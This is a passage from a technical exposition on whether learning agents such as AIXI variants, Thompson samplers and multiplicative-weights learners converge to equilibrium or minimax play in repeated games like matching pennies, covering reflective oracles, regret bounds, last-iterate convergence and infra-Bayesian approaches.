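The mixture can give heads a probability of exactly 1/2 because it contains D′, whose behaviour depends on the oracle. Suppose D′ has a posterior weight of 0.2 and, for simplicity, that the other hypotheses together give heads a fixed probability of 0.55. These other hypotheses contribute 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 to the mixture's probability of heads. If the oracle always answered that heads was likelier, D′ would show tails and the mixture's probability of heads would be only 0.44. If it always answered that tails was likelier, D′ would show heads and the probability would be 0.64. Both answers would be wrong, so the oracle must randomise so that D′ shows heads 30% of the time, which gives 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5.

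If the other hypotheses instead give heads a probability of 0.7, the mixture gives heads a probability of at least 0.56, whatever D′ does. D′ shows tails for certain, which raises its posterior weight from 0.2 to about 0.45. If the other forecasts stay at 0.7 in the next round, D′ can now produce an exact tie by showing heads 26% of the time.

Unlike D, D′ cannot win every round against a short-sighted A. Dominance also limits how far the probabilities of D′ can stay from one half in tied rounds, since ζ would otherwise fall further and further behind D′. These probabilities approach one half, and A wins about half the rounds in the long run, whichever side it shows.

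### Must all players share one oracle?

All these results assume that the players consult the same oracle. Reflective oracles can differ in how they answer exact ties and in how they complete programs that run forever. If A uses one oracle and B another, B's policy may lie outside A's class, so dominance no longer guarantees that A learns to predict B.

In some games, sharing an oracle also lets the players coordinate. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose left or both choose right, and nothing otherwise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so one oracle makes both players choose left and another makes both choose right. If one player uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they get nothing, although each acts optimally assuming the other shares its oracle.

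When two players who know each other's programs play a single round of a zero-sum game, every reflective oracle gives each of them a minimax strategy. The expected payoff is therefore the value of the game, even if the players use different oracles.

The objection is more serious for learning agents. Wyeth and colleagues show that every computable policy belongs to the class whichever oracle one chooses, so computable opponents cause no difficulty. They leave open whether any other policy belongs to the class under every oracle. A Bayes-optimal opponent with a different oracle need not be computable, so it may fall outside A's class. A may still learn to predict the moves such an opponent actually makes, but this is not guaranteed in general.

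Players could agree on an oracle in advance. The search algorithm defines a particular one once the order in which it goes through the queries and tables is fixed, but the players would then have to agree on the algorithm instead. At any finite time, players who have run it for different numbers of steps may also hold different tables. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or subagents within a single mind. AIXI itself consults no oracle, so none of this places either of Hutter's original agents in the other's class.

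### Agents that predict their own actions

A common oracle is easier to justify if an agent uses it to model both its surroundings and itself. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour. Self-AIXI has a mixture over the policies it might be following, whereas AIXI searches for the best plan. It updates this mixture on its own past actions, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes. For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

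Predicting its own actions saves the agent from searching for a plan, but can also stop it from carrying out a good one. Take the earlier opponent B₁, who switches from 60% heads to always heads once A has shown ten tails in a row. With a discount factor of 0.99, always showing heads is worth 0.6 to A, while showing ten tails and then switching to heads is worth about 0.94. An AIXI that knew it was facing B₁ would show the ten tails. Self-AIXI starts only if it assigns a high enough probability to finishing, which is at least about 0.6% if the alternative is going back to heads after the first tails. Below that, it keeps showing heads, which makes it even more confident that it will show heads in future.

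Catt and colleagues argued that under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. One assumption is that the class of policies Self-AIXI considers includes its own policy, but they didn't construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class built from a reflective oracle has this property. Self-AIXI only compares the expected rewards of its actions, so it again needs only one oracle query to choose between two actions. The result also holds if the environment can query the oracle.

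The proof still needs another assumption, about how well the agent predicts what would happen if it acted differently. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition slightly unnatural and say that no one has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids such assumptions by making the agent take a random action with a small probability ε in every round, and gives a proof that this agent eventually comes close to optimal play. Against B₁, random actions will eventually produce ten tails in a row. With ε = 0.1 and an agent that otherwise always shows heads, this takes about ten trillion rounds on average.

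AIXI is not a satisfactory model of an agent that is part of its own world, even with a joint model of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine this version of AIXI and set out to prove that several commonly alleged failures occur. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the joint model with reflective oracles. Its agents consider whole universes, each containing the agent and everyone else, and give more weight to simpler ones. Two copies of the same program take little more space to describe than one, so this prior favours universes in which other agents resemble the agent itself, which makes the agent's own choices evidence about what the others will do.

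This can lead such agents to cooperate where ordinary players would not. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, suppose an agent believes that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability c. It expects a payoff of 3c from cooperating and c + 4(1 − c) = 4 − 3c from defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if c is above 2/3, although defection is always better against an opponent whose choice is fixed. The paper proves that its agents converge to what it calls subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent responds optimally to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are connected with those of others. These equilibria need not be Nash equilibria, so this convergence result does not imply minimax play in a zero-sum game.

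## What is proved about convergence, and what it means in a zero-sum game

With a class that contains its own Bayes-optimal agents, every player can start out with some belief in the policy the others really follow. Whether the players then reach an equilibrium depends on what else they know. Wyeth and colleagues prove a result for each of three cases:

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
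|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's programs | Exact best responses | They play a Nash equilibrium from the first move |
| The game, which repeats forever | Bayes-optimally | With probability 1, play eventually stays within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the other players | Thompson sampling | The probability that each policy is an ε-best response tends to 1 |

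In all three cases the players discount future rewards and share one reflective oracle.

### Players who know the game

In the first case, the players have nothing to learn. Each player's program has every player's code, including its own, so it can work out the consequences of each action and query the oracle to find which is best. This shows that the class contains an equilibrium for any game whose rules a program can carry out, but not that players who start uncertain would find it.

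In the second case, the players know the rules but not each other's policies. The same game repeats forever, its payoffs are computable, and everyone sees all the actions. Each player expects every other player to follow the mixture ζ, and chooses a policy from the class that is optimal under this belief. Most of Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold by assumption. The remaining condition, absolute continuity, holds because each player's policy belongs to the class and ζ dominates the class. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies the convergence in the table.

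The policies have to come from the class, and Bayes-optimality alone doesn't ensure that they do. A player who broke every tie by choosing heads would also be Bayes-optimal. But two such players would be deterministic, and deterministic players who know the rules of matching pennies can't both learn to predict each other.

Wyeth and colleagues apply the theorem to matching pennies with a geometric discount factor γ close to 0. Such players care little about anything beyond the next round, so an equilibrium of the repeated game must be close to the equilibrium of a single round. The players therefore end up showing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. The bounds derived below show that the same happens in the limit for any γ below 1.

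### Why an unknown game needs Thompson sampling

AIXI doesn't know the rules of the game it is playing, and for players in this position, a grain of truth does not guarantee convergence to Nash play. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies with two Bayes-optimal agents that share a reflective oracle. A repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while B always shows heads. A wins two thirds of the rounds, although it could win all of them by always showing heads. B could win all of them by repeating tails, tails, heads. Both agents keep to their sequences because, under their dogmatic priors, any departure probably leads to a reward of 0 forever.

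In this match, each agent's class contains its true environment. So when the rules are unknown, enlarging AIXI's class to include the opponent isn't enough to produce convergence.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for a simpler learning problem, makes the agent explore more. In the version that Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior weight, follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis for one effective horizon, and then draws again. An effective horizon is long enough to contain all but a small fraction of the discounted future. If that fraction is 1%, the horizon lasts 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. The fraction shrinks over time, so the horizon grows longer.

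The earlier opponents B₁ and B₂ behave identically until A has shown ten tails in a row. After that, B₁ always shows heads and B₂ tosses a fair coin. Suppose γ is 0.99 and A gives B₁ a weight of 10%. A Bayes-optimal agent never shows the ten tails, because it expects about 0.54 from doing so and 0.60 from always showing heads. A Thompson sampler has a 10% chance of drawing B₁ each time it samples, and when it does, it shows the ten tails. After 50 draws, the chance that it still hasn't shown them is about 0.5%. The sampler has to keep each hypothesis for a whole stretch, because if it drew a new one every round, it would need to draw B₁ ten times in a row, which has a chance of one in ten billion.

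A dogmatic prior fails against this method for the same reason. Even if the hypothesis that the agent will be punished for departing from its routine has a weight of 99%, the agent eventually draws a hypothesis under which departing earns more reward. It departs, receives no punishment, and the hypothesis that predicted punishment loses all its weight.

### Why Thompson sampling works

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that a Thompson sampler's expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment in its class. The shortfall is the discounted reward that the best policy could still obtain from the present history, minus what the sampler's own policy will obtain.

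The proof starts from the fact that the posterior weights converge. The true environment μ keeps a positive weight, and late in the match almost all the weight lies on finitely many hypotheses whose weights do not shrink to zero. These hypotheses must make nearly the same predictions about play under the sampler's own policy, because otherwise the observations would keep shifting weight between them.

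The surviving hypotheses must also agree about policies that the sampler might follow. If a surviving hypothesis always has weight at least 0.1, the sampler draws it twice in a row with probability at least 0.01, and two draws cover a full horizon from any point in the first stretch. If two survivors differed by 0.2 about the results of this hypothesis's optimal policy, their forecasts for the sampler's actual play would differ by at least 0.002. Differences in the forecasts for actual play tend to zero, so differences about the optimal policy must too.

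Let ρ be the hypothesis that the sampler has drawn. Write V_μ(π) for the value of policy π in environment μ, and π_μ and π_ρ for the optimal policies of the two environments. If the two environments agree to within some small η about the value of both policies, then

V_μ(π_μ) ≤ V_ρ(π_μ) + η ≤ V_ρ(π_ρ) + η ≤ V_μ(π_ρ) + 2η.

The middle step holds because π_ρ is optimal in ρ. The sampler therefore follows a policy that is within 2η of the best policy for the true environment, even if ρ is the wrong hypothesis.

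To apply this to a game, Wyeth and colleagues treat the rules and the other players as a single environment. They let the shared oracle complete programs for environments as well as policies, so the class contains every computable game combined with any opponents from the policy class. They also show that a program with access to the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling, so each sampler's environment is in the class even when the other players are Thompson samplers too. Each player's expected shortfall tends to zero, and so does the probability that the shortfall is ε or more. For example, if the expected shortfall is 0.0001, the probability that the shortfall is 0.01 or more is at most 1%.

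The game doesn't have to be repeated, and the players don't need to know that other players exist. But the prior weights must add up to 1, and a program must be able to compute them to any precision. A weight of 1/(i(i + 1)) for the i-th program meets both conditions, while AIXI's simplicity weights, 2^(−K), meet neither. If the weights add up to less than 1, a draw may produce no hypothesis, and the agent would be stuck.

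### From approximate equilibrium to the value of the game

In a zero-sum game, these results can be turned into statements about payoffs and moves. Suppose that both players discount in the same way and that their payoffs, between 0 and 1, add up to 1. Write u(a, b) for A's expected payoff when A follows policy a and B follows policy b, and v for the value of the game to A. If a and b form an ε-Nash equilibrium, A's payoff is less than ε below the best possible against b. The best possible is at least v, because A could use a minimax strategy. So

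u(a, b) > max_a′ u(a′, b) − ε ≥ v − ε.

The same reasoning for B gives u(a, b) < v + ε, so each player's payoff is within ε of the game's value to that player.

It also follows that each policy is nearly a minimax strategy. B can't gain ε or more by changing policy, so A's payoff can't fall by ε or more, whatever B does instead:

min_b′ u(a, b′) > u(a, b) − ε > v − 2ε.

With ε = 0.001 in matching pennies, A's payoff lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and A's policy secures at least 0.498 against any opponent.

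This limits how far A's next move can be from a fair coin toss. Suppose A shows heads with probability p in the next round. An opponent who knows p can show the side less likely to match, which wins with probability 1/2 + |p − 1/2|, and toss a fair coin in every later round. The next round carries a share 1 − γ of the total payoff, so A gets

1/2 − (1 − γ)|p − 1/2|.

Since A's policy secures more than 1/2 − 2ε, it follows that

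|p − 1/2| < 2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.001, A's and B's probabilities of heads are each within 0.02 of one half at γ = 0.9 and within 0.2 at γ = 0.99.

The bound is looser for patient players because a single round matters less to them. Suppose both players toss fair coins, except that A shows heads with probability 0.59 in the next round. At γ = 0.99, B could gain only 0.0009 by exploiting this, so the two policies still form a 0.001-Nash equilibrium. A would lose much more if the bias lasted. An opponent who exploited every bias in turn would gain the discounted average of all of them, so this average must be below 2ε, or 0.002, for any γ. If ε tends to zero while γ stays fixed, the bound on each move also tends to zero.

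### What follows for each kind of player

The players who know each other's programs are in exact equilibrium, so ε is zero. In a zero-sum game they follow minimax strategies, and in matching pennies each shows heads with probability exactly one half in every round.

For the Bayesian players who know only the game, the theorem is that their play comes within ε of equilibrium play. Under Kalai and Lehrer's definition of closeness, any probability or expected payoff then differs from that of equilibrium play by at most 2ε. The payoffs are therefore within 3ε of the game's value, and in matching pennies the next-move probabilities are within 2ε/(1 − γ) + 2ε of one half. The theorem holds for every ε, so with probability 1 both players' chances of showing heads tend to one half. This is policy convergence, the strictest reading of Hutter's question, and the payoffs and frequencies also converge.

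There is also a shorter proof that these players' payoffs converge, which doesn't use the second half of Kalai and Lehrer's argument. A player who knows the rules always expects at least its share of the value, since it could switch to a minimax strategy at any time. As its forecasts merge with the actual play, the payoff it expects approaches the payoff it will get. Each player therefore gets at least its share of the value, up to an error that tends to zero. The shares add up to the total payoff, so neither player can get noticeably more than its share.

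The 2ε guarantee is harder to transfer to A's actual policy, which may differ from the nearby equilibrium policy after moves that B never makes. If B always plays the same move in some game, A may have mistaken beliefs about how B would continue after a different one, and respond badly. This problem disappears in matching pennies because both players show each side about half the time, so every possible sequence of the next ten rounds has a probability of about one in a million. Once the play is close enough to equilibrium play, A's moves must be close to fair coin tosses after each of these sequences. The same argument works for any fixed number of rounds, so A's actual policy eventually guarantees nearly 1/2 against any opponent.

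For the Thompson samplers, the theorem applies directly to the policies. With probability tending to 1, each policy is an ε-best response to the other's actual policy, and the bounds for ε-Nash equilibria hold. In matching pennies, A's probability of heads here means the probability given the moves so far, averaged over the hypotheses A might have drawn. A may be certain to show heads because of its latest draw, but its opponent can't see which hypothesis A drew. The expected reward in each round also tends to 1/2 for both players.

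In a game that doesn't restart each round, the payoff converges to the value of the position the players have reached. This may be worse than the value at the start, because exploration can do permanent damage. This can't happen in matching pennies, because every round begins with the same value.

### Why it doesn't matter which equilibrium the players reach

In many games, knowing that players will reach an equilibrium reveals little about their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game described earlier, the outcome depends on the players' priors or on their common oracle.

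In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so the payoff to which the players converge does not depend on their priors or on the choice of a common oracle. The players can even use policies from different equilibria. If A's policy a comes from one ε-Nash equilibrium and B's policy b comes from another, a guarantees A more than v − 2ε and b holds A below v + 2ε, where v is the value of the game to A. A's payoff is therefore still within 2ε of v.

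The moves can still depend on which equilibrium the players reach. If both can force a draw in a chess-like game, they may settle on any of several sequences of moves that end in a draw. Matching pennies has only one pair of minimax strategies, so the players' behaviour in that game is also determined.

Zero-sum games with three or more players lack this property. Two players can agree on different ways to gain at the third's expense, so different equilibria may have different payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues' theorems cover such games, but the bounds derived above do not.

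### How long convergence takes

None of the theorems gives a time by which the players will be within a given ε of equilibrium. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues think concrete convergence rates for Thompson sampling are probably impossible in classes this large. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says Bayesian predictions converge very fast, based on bounds like Solomonoff's, but such bounds don't determine when the errors occur.

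For Bayesian players who know the rules and look only one round ahead, the total does yield a useful count. Suppose that in some round each player's forecast of the other's probability of heads is off by less than 0.1. If A strictly prefers heads, it shows heads with probability 1. B's forecast is nearly right, so B shows tails with probability 1. A's forecast is nearly right too, so A should prefer tails, a contradiction. The other cases lead to similar contradictions. Both players must therefore be indifferent, so both forecasts are exactly one half and both actual probabilities are within 0.1 of it.

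If each player's policy has weight 2^(−1000) in the other's mixture, the expected sum of each player's squared forecast errors is at most about 693. Each player's forecast is then off by 0.1 or more in at most about 69,300 rounds on average. Over an endless match, at least one player's probability of heads is more than 0.1 from one half in at most about 139,000 rounds on average. This argument fails for players who plan ahead, because their best action also depends on forecasts for many later rounds.

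Another weakness of the guarantee for unknown games is that it holds only in probability. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues give an example in which a Thompson sampler goes on making mistakes forever. The agent can earn 1/2 at every step or take a two-step detour that earns nothing unless a better path has opened. The path never opens in the true environment, but for every k the class contains an environment in which it opens after step k. The agent can never rule out all of these, so it keeps checking. After the first step of a detour it would do better to turn back, but it takes the second because it is following the hypothesis it has drawn. At γ = 0.9, its shortfall at that moment is at least 0.045. This happens infinitely often, although its probability at any given time tends to zero.

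### How far these agents are from AIXI

With a suitable oracle, the policies in all these results are limit-computable if the game and the prior are computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that an AIXI built on such an oracle has an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. They see this as a promising way to approximate AIXI. But the convergence theorems apply to the policies the algorithm approaches in the limit. A player that must move after a finite time would use an unfinished table of oracle answers, which may contain errors, and the theorems don't cover a match between two such players.

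AIXI differs from the players in all of these theorems. It doesn't use an oracle, and the other AIXI is outside its hypothesis class. The result for Bayesian players in a known game doesn't apply because AIXI doesn't know the rules, and the result for unknown games requires players that sample hypotheses, which AIXI doesn't do.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says the 2016 and 2025 papers solved the grain of truth problem for agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment. The embedded agents it describes are not guaranteed to approach minimax play, even with a grain of truth.

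Suppose two such agents always show heads in matching pennies, so that B loses every round. If B believes that A is so similar to itself that A would switch to tails if B did, B expects to lose whatever it shows. Showing heads is then a best response to B's beliefs, and the actual play never contradicts them. An ordinary Bayesian player who knew the rules would treat A's coin as independent of its own choice in that round. Once it had learned to expect heads, it would show tails and win.

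## Reaching the value of the game without a correct model of the opponent

A player who knows the rules of matching pennies can win half the rounds on average by tossing a fair coin, without learning anything. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, give reasons to learn anyway: the player may not know the payoffs, the game may be too large to solve, or the opponent may play badly enough that the player can get more than the value of the game. The learning rule they analyse uses no hypotheses about the opponent, so its guarantee holds against an AIXI agent as well as against a program.

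### Regret and multiplicative weights

A learner's regret after T rounds is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the learner's own total. If B has shown heads in 60 of 100 rounds, A would have won 60 by always showing heads, so if A has won 55, its regret is 5. The aim is for regret divided by T to tend to zero whatever the opponent does.

The multiplicative-weights rule starts by giving every action a weight of 1. In each round, the player chooses an action at random in proportion to the weights. It then multiplies each action's weight by β^loss, where β is a number below 1 and the loss, between 0 and 1, is what that action would have cost in the round. In matching pennies, A therefore shrinks the weight of the side that would have lost. With β = 0.8, four rounds might go like this:

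| Round | Weights of heads, tails | A's chance of showing heads | B's coin | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.500 | heads | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1, 0.8 | 0.556 | heads | 0.556 |
| 3 | 1, 0.64 | 0.610 | tails | 0.390 |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.64 | 0.556 | heads | 0.556 |

A wins two of these rounds on average, and always showing heads would have won three, so A's expected regret is about 1.

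The bound on regret has a short proof. Let L be A's expected total loss, L* the total loss of the best of the n actions, and ℓ A's expected loss in a given round. The best action's weight ends at β^(L*), so the total weight is at least that. Each round multiplies the total weight by at most 1 − (1 − β)ℓ, which is at most e^(−(1−β)ℓ). Since the total starts at n,

β^(L*) ≤ n e^(−(1−β)L), and therefore L ≤ (L* ln(1/β) + ln n) / (1 − β).

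As in the proof of dominance, one term bounds the whole sum from below. Here, though, nothing has to be true of the opponent.

For a match of 10,000 rounds, Freund and Schapire's formula sets β at about 0.988. Playing one of the two sides of the coin in every round would have won at least half of them, so L* is at most 5,000 and L is at most about 5,089. A therefore wins at least 49.1% of the rounds on average, whoever B is. In any game with n actions, the average loss per round over T rounds exceeds that of the best single action by at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T.

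B may know A's probabilities in advance, but not the outcome of A's random choice. Policy D wins every round against a short-sighted Bayesian player. If A instead uses multiplicative weights with β = 0.988, a similar opponent always shows the side that A is less likely to show, but this lowers A's chance of winning only to 0.497, and only in every second round.

### From low regret to the value of the game

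Let u(a, b) be A's expected payoff in one round, v the value of the game to A, and U A's average payoff over T rounds. Write ā and b̄ for the averages of the strategies the two players used, and r_A and r_B for their average regrets. A fixed action earns the same on average against B's successive strategies as it does against b̄, so

U = max_a u(a, b̄) − r_A ≥ v − r_A.

The inequality holds because A can get at least v against any strategy, including b̄. The same reasoning for B gives

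U = min_b u(ā, b) + r_B ≤ v + r_B.

If both average regrets tend to zero, the average payoff therefore tends to the value. Combining the two lines also gives

max_a u(a, b̄) − min_b u(ā, b) = r_A + r_B.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves this equality for a wider class of zero-sum games. Since v lies between the two terms on the left, ā secures at least v − r_A − r_B against any opponent. In the match of 10,000 rounds, each average regret is at most 0.0089, so ā wins at least 48.2% of the time against any opponent.

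The derivation assumes the minimax theorem, but Freund and Schapire also prove the theorem with the same rule. They run it against an opponent who knows the learner's probabilities and always picks the most damaging reply. Averaging the strategies proves that the two sides of the theorem's equation differ by an arbitrarily small amount. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), the later journal article, includes this proof and shows that a variant of the rule is optimal in a strong sense.

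Small regret for A is enough for A to get at least about v, but B's regret must also be small to ensure that the payoff settles at v. In matching pennies, two such learners achieve payoff convergence, and they also achieve frequency convergence because the only minimax pair has each player choosing heads and tails with probability one half.

### Strategies that spiral away from equilibrium

Reaching the value of the game does not imply that the policies converge. If A plays heads more often, B learns to play tails more often. A then shifts towards tails, B shifts back towards heads, and the cycle repeats. Each player's average probability of heads can stay near one half while its probability in each round keeps moving above and below that.

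Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the circles widen if the game has an equilibrium in which both players use every action. The players' strategies move away from that equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. The result extends to players with different or even decreasing step sizes and to related rules such as gradient descent. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, contrasts this with the continuous-time version of the rule, under which the strategies keep returning close to where they started. The circles widen when players learn in separate rounds because each update overshoots the circle a little.

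To calculate the drift near the equilibrium of matching pennies, suppose both players use β = 0.8 and each sees the other's exact probabilities. A starts at 51% heads and B at 50%. One cycle takes about 57 rounds and makes the deviation about 42% larger, so after five cycles A is at about 56%. The drift also occurs when the players see only the coins. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that strategies still approach the boundary when players sample their actions. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, the strategies don't stay within a reasonable distance of the equilibrium.

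Regret can be low despite this movement. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) uses the divergence to prove that the average regret of gradient descent with a constant step size goes to zero in two-action games.

### Convergence in the last round

A small change to the rule reverses the spiral. The optimistic version counts the most recent round twice, which amounts to assuming that the next round will resemble it. In the example above, each cycle then shrinks the deviation by about 30%.

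How fast optimistic multiplicative weights converges depends on the game. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) study games with a single equilibrium that uses every action, the least likely with probability δ. The distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially, but the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially in 1/δ, and they prove that the rule cannot avoid this dependence. Convergence is slow because strategies that give some action almost no probability hardly respond to new payoffs. Matching pennies is a favourable case, with δ = 1/2. But for any number of rounds, there is a two-action game in which the final strategies are still a fixed distance from equilibrium.

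Cai and colleagues avoid the slow cases by having each player play the running average of the strategies that an inner learner proposes. The inner learner needs the payoffs its actions would have earned against the opponent's latest inner strategy, which the opponent never plays. The player can calculate these because payoffs are linear. Suppose B's inner learner proposed heads with probability 0.4 and then 0.5, and in round three B plays heads with probability 0.5. The three proposals average 0.5, so the latest is 0.6. With optimistic multiplicative weights as the inner learner, both players in a two-action game are within about 2.8/T of a best response in round T, or 0.0028 after 1,000 rounds. This result requires both players to follow the scheme and to see the expected payoff of every action, not just the result of one toss.

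If players see only their own payoffs, their strategies converge more slowly than the averages of those strategies can. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove that the strategies' typical distance from equilibrium after T rounds, measured as a root mean square, can't shrink faster than T^(−1/4), whereas averaged strategies can achieve T^(−1/2). Halving the distance thus takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four. Against a minimax opponent, all of a player's useful actions are equally good, so as B approaches minimax play, A can learn less and less from its payoffs about which mix to use.

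Cai and colleagues reached a rate of T^(−1/5) in this setting. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) notes that neither of Fiegel and colleagues' methods fully achieved T^(−1/4) without coordination or a horizon fixed in advance, and presents a method that does. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) obtains the same rate for more general sets of strategies. With richer feedback, the best attainable rate is not fully understood even for this simplest kind of zero-sum game, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

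The T^(−1/4) limit doesn't apply to Hutter's players, who see each other's moves. Fiegel and colleagues point out that such players can estimate every payoff and then play the minimax strategy for their estimates, which gives a rate of T^(−1/2) if they keep trying every action.

### Why ordinary regret misjudges opponents who react

The comparison with a fixed action takes the opponent's moves as given, which is misleading when the opponent reacts to the player's moves, as tit-for-tat does. In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 4 once and then 1 per round. Cooperating against the same defections would have earned 0, so the player's regret is zero. A player who always cooperates earns 3 per round, but its regret grows by 1 every round because defecting against the same move would have earned 4.

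Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, solve this by following one strategy for a stretch of rounds and judging it on the whole stretch. Over one round, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. Over two rounds, cooperating earns 6 if the player cooperated just before and 3 if it defected, while defecting earns 5 and 2, so cooperating is better in both cases. Other opponents take longer to respond, so the stretches have to keep growing.

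### Follow or Explore

Poland and Hutter's algorithm, Follow or Explore, chooses among strategies called experts. In the universal version, every program is an expert, with prior weight 2^(−length). At its t-th decision, the algorithm works as follows:

1. With probability t^(−1/4) it explores: it draws an expert at random according to the prior weights.
2. Otherwise it follows the expert with the best record, after adding a penalty for complexity and a random perturbation that makes the choice hard to predict.
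3. The chosen expert controls play for a stretch of about t^(1/16) rounds.
4. If the algorithm was exploring, it divides the expert's loss by the probability of having drawn it in this way and adds the result to the expert's record.

The division corrects for how rarely the algorithm tries each expert. If an expert has a 1/100 chance of being tried and its loss is 3, its estimated loss is 300 when the algorithm tries it and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is right on average. The algorithm adds experts with small weights only later, to keep the estimates bounded.

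In their companion paper on matrix games, Poland and Hutter state the guarantee for a finite class of n equally weighted experts, with stretches of about t^(1/8) rounds at decision t. After T rounds, the average loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most a constant times n²T^(−1/10). Halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many rounds. The stretches also grow slowly, reaching two rounds at decision 256 and ten rounds at decision 100 million.

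For the class of all programs, the bound has an extra term of order w^(−22)/T, where w is the expert's weight. For a ten-bit program, this term stays above 1 for about 10^66 rounds, ignoring constants. The short-sighted version of AIXI, by contrast, makes fewer than 1,024 errors on a fixed sequence when K + c is ten bits. Poland and Hutter improve the T^(−1/10) term to nearly T^(−1/3), but their bound has a larger power of 1/w. They concede that the bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small classes, and they consider the algorithm too defensive to learn quickly.

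With all programs as experts, the algorithm is not computable, because no method can determine in general whether an expert will ever give its advice. Cutting each expert off after a set number of steps, such as 2^t, makes the algorithm computable. It then competes with every strategy that finishes within the limits.

The guarantee compares the algorithm's performance with what each expert would achieve starting from the algorithm's actual situation. Exploration that does permanent damage, such as playing ten tails in a row against B₂, therefore causes no regret, because every expert would suffer from the damage too. In Poland and Hutter's harsher example, one wrong action leads to "hell", and leaving hell at time t requires t correct actions in a row. The algorithm explores so much that it almost surely ends up in hell forever.

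A class of deterministic programs also fails to guarantee the value of matching pennies. When each expert program controls play for a long stretch, an opponent who recognises it can win the rest of the stretch, so every expert ends up with a bad record. Adding an expert that tosses fair coins fixes this, because it wins half its rounds on average whatever the history. When two algorithms that include this expert play each other, the average payoff of each approaches 1/2, and neither needs a hypothesis that describes the other.

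### Planning for the worst case

A third approach keeps hypotheses but allows them to leave parts of the environment unspecified. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020 as infra-Bayesianism. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent values a policy by its lowest expected reward over the set. If the agent is unsure which set is right, it averages these worst cases using prior weights.

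Suppose A's hypothesis is that B may follow any policy, as long as B can't see A's coin in advance. A's best policy is then its minimax strategy, so randomising is strictly better here, whereas for AIXI it never is. Now suppose the hypothesis is that B shows heads in every even round and may do anything in odd rounds. A can win all the even rounds and, on average, half the odd ones, so it can secure 3/4 of the rounds. This hypothesis can be true of an incomputable opponent, because it doesn't restrict B's choices in odd rounds.

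Kosoy's 2024 paper on imprecise bandits turns this idea into a learning guarantee. In every round the agent picks an option, and an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes from a set attached to that option. The agent knows only a class of possibilities for these sets. Kosoy measures regret against the value of this zero-sum game and bounds that regret for classes that resemble linear bandit problems, in which rewards depend linearly on the choice. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a broader range of decision problems, in which the adversary may react to everything that has happened, but they gave no efficient algorithm.

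If one of A's sets of hypotheses correctly describes B and the class is learnable, these results guarantee that A's average reward eventually reaches at least the worst case for that set. If B plays worse than this worst case assumes, in a way no hypothesis captures, A is not guaranteed to benefit. The results cover particular classes and do not establish the same guarantee for a class containing all computable sets of hypotheses.

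### Guaranteed value or exploitation

The routes trade assumptions about the opponent against what they promise to win from a weak one:

| Learner | What the guarantee requires | What it can win from a weak opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian player in a known game | Beliefs that allow for the actual play | Whatever its forecasts reveal, but it may never test for more |
| Thompson sampler | The true environment in its class | Nearly the most available from the position reached |
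| Multiplicative weights | Knowing what each action would have earned | As much as the best single action |
| Follow or Explore | An expert that randomises, to secure the value | As much as the best expert from the actual situation |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | A set that covers the opponent, in a learnable class | The worst case over that set |

An opponent who alternates between heads and tails shows the difference. The best single action wins half the rounds, so multiplicative weights guarantees no more than that. A Bayesian player who knows the rules learns to win almost every round. Follow or Explore also learns to do this, but very slowly.

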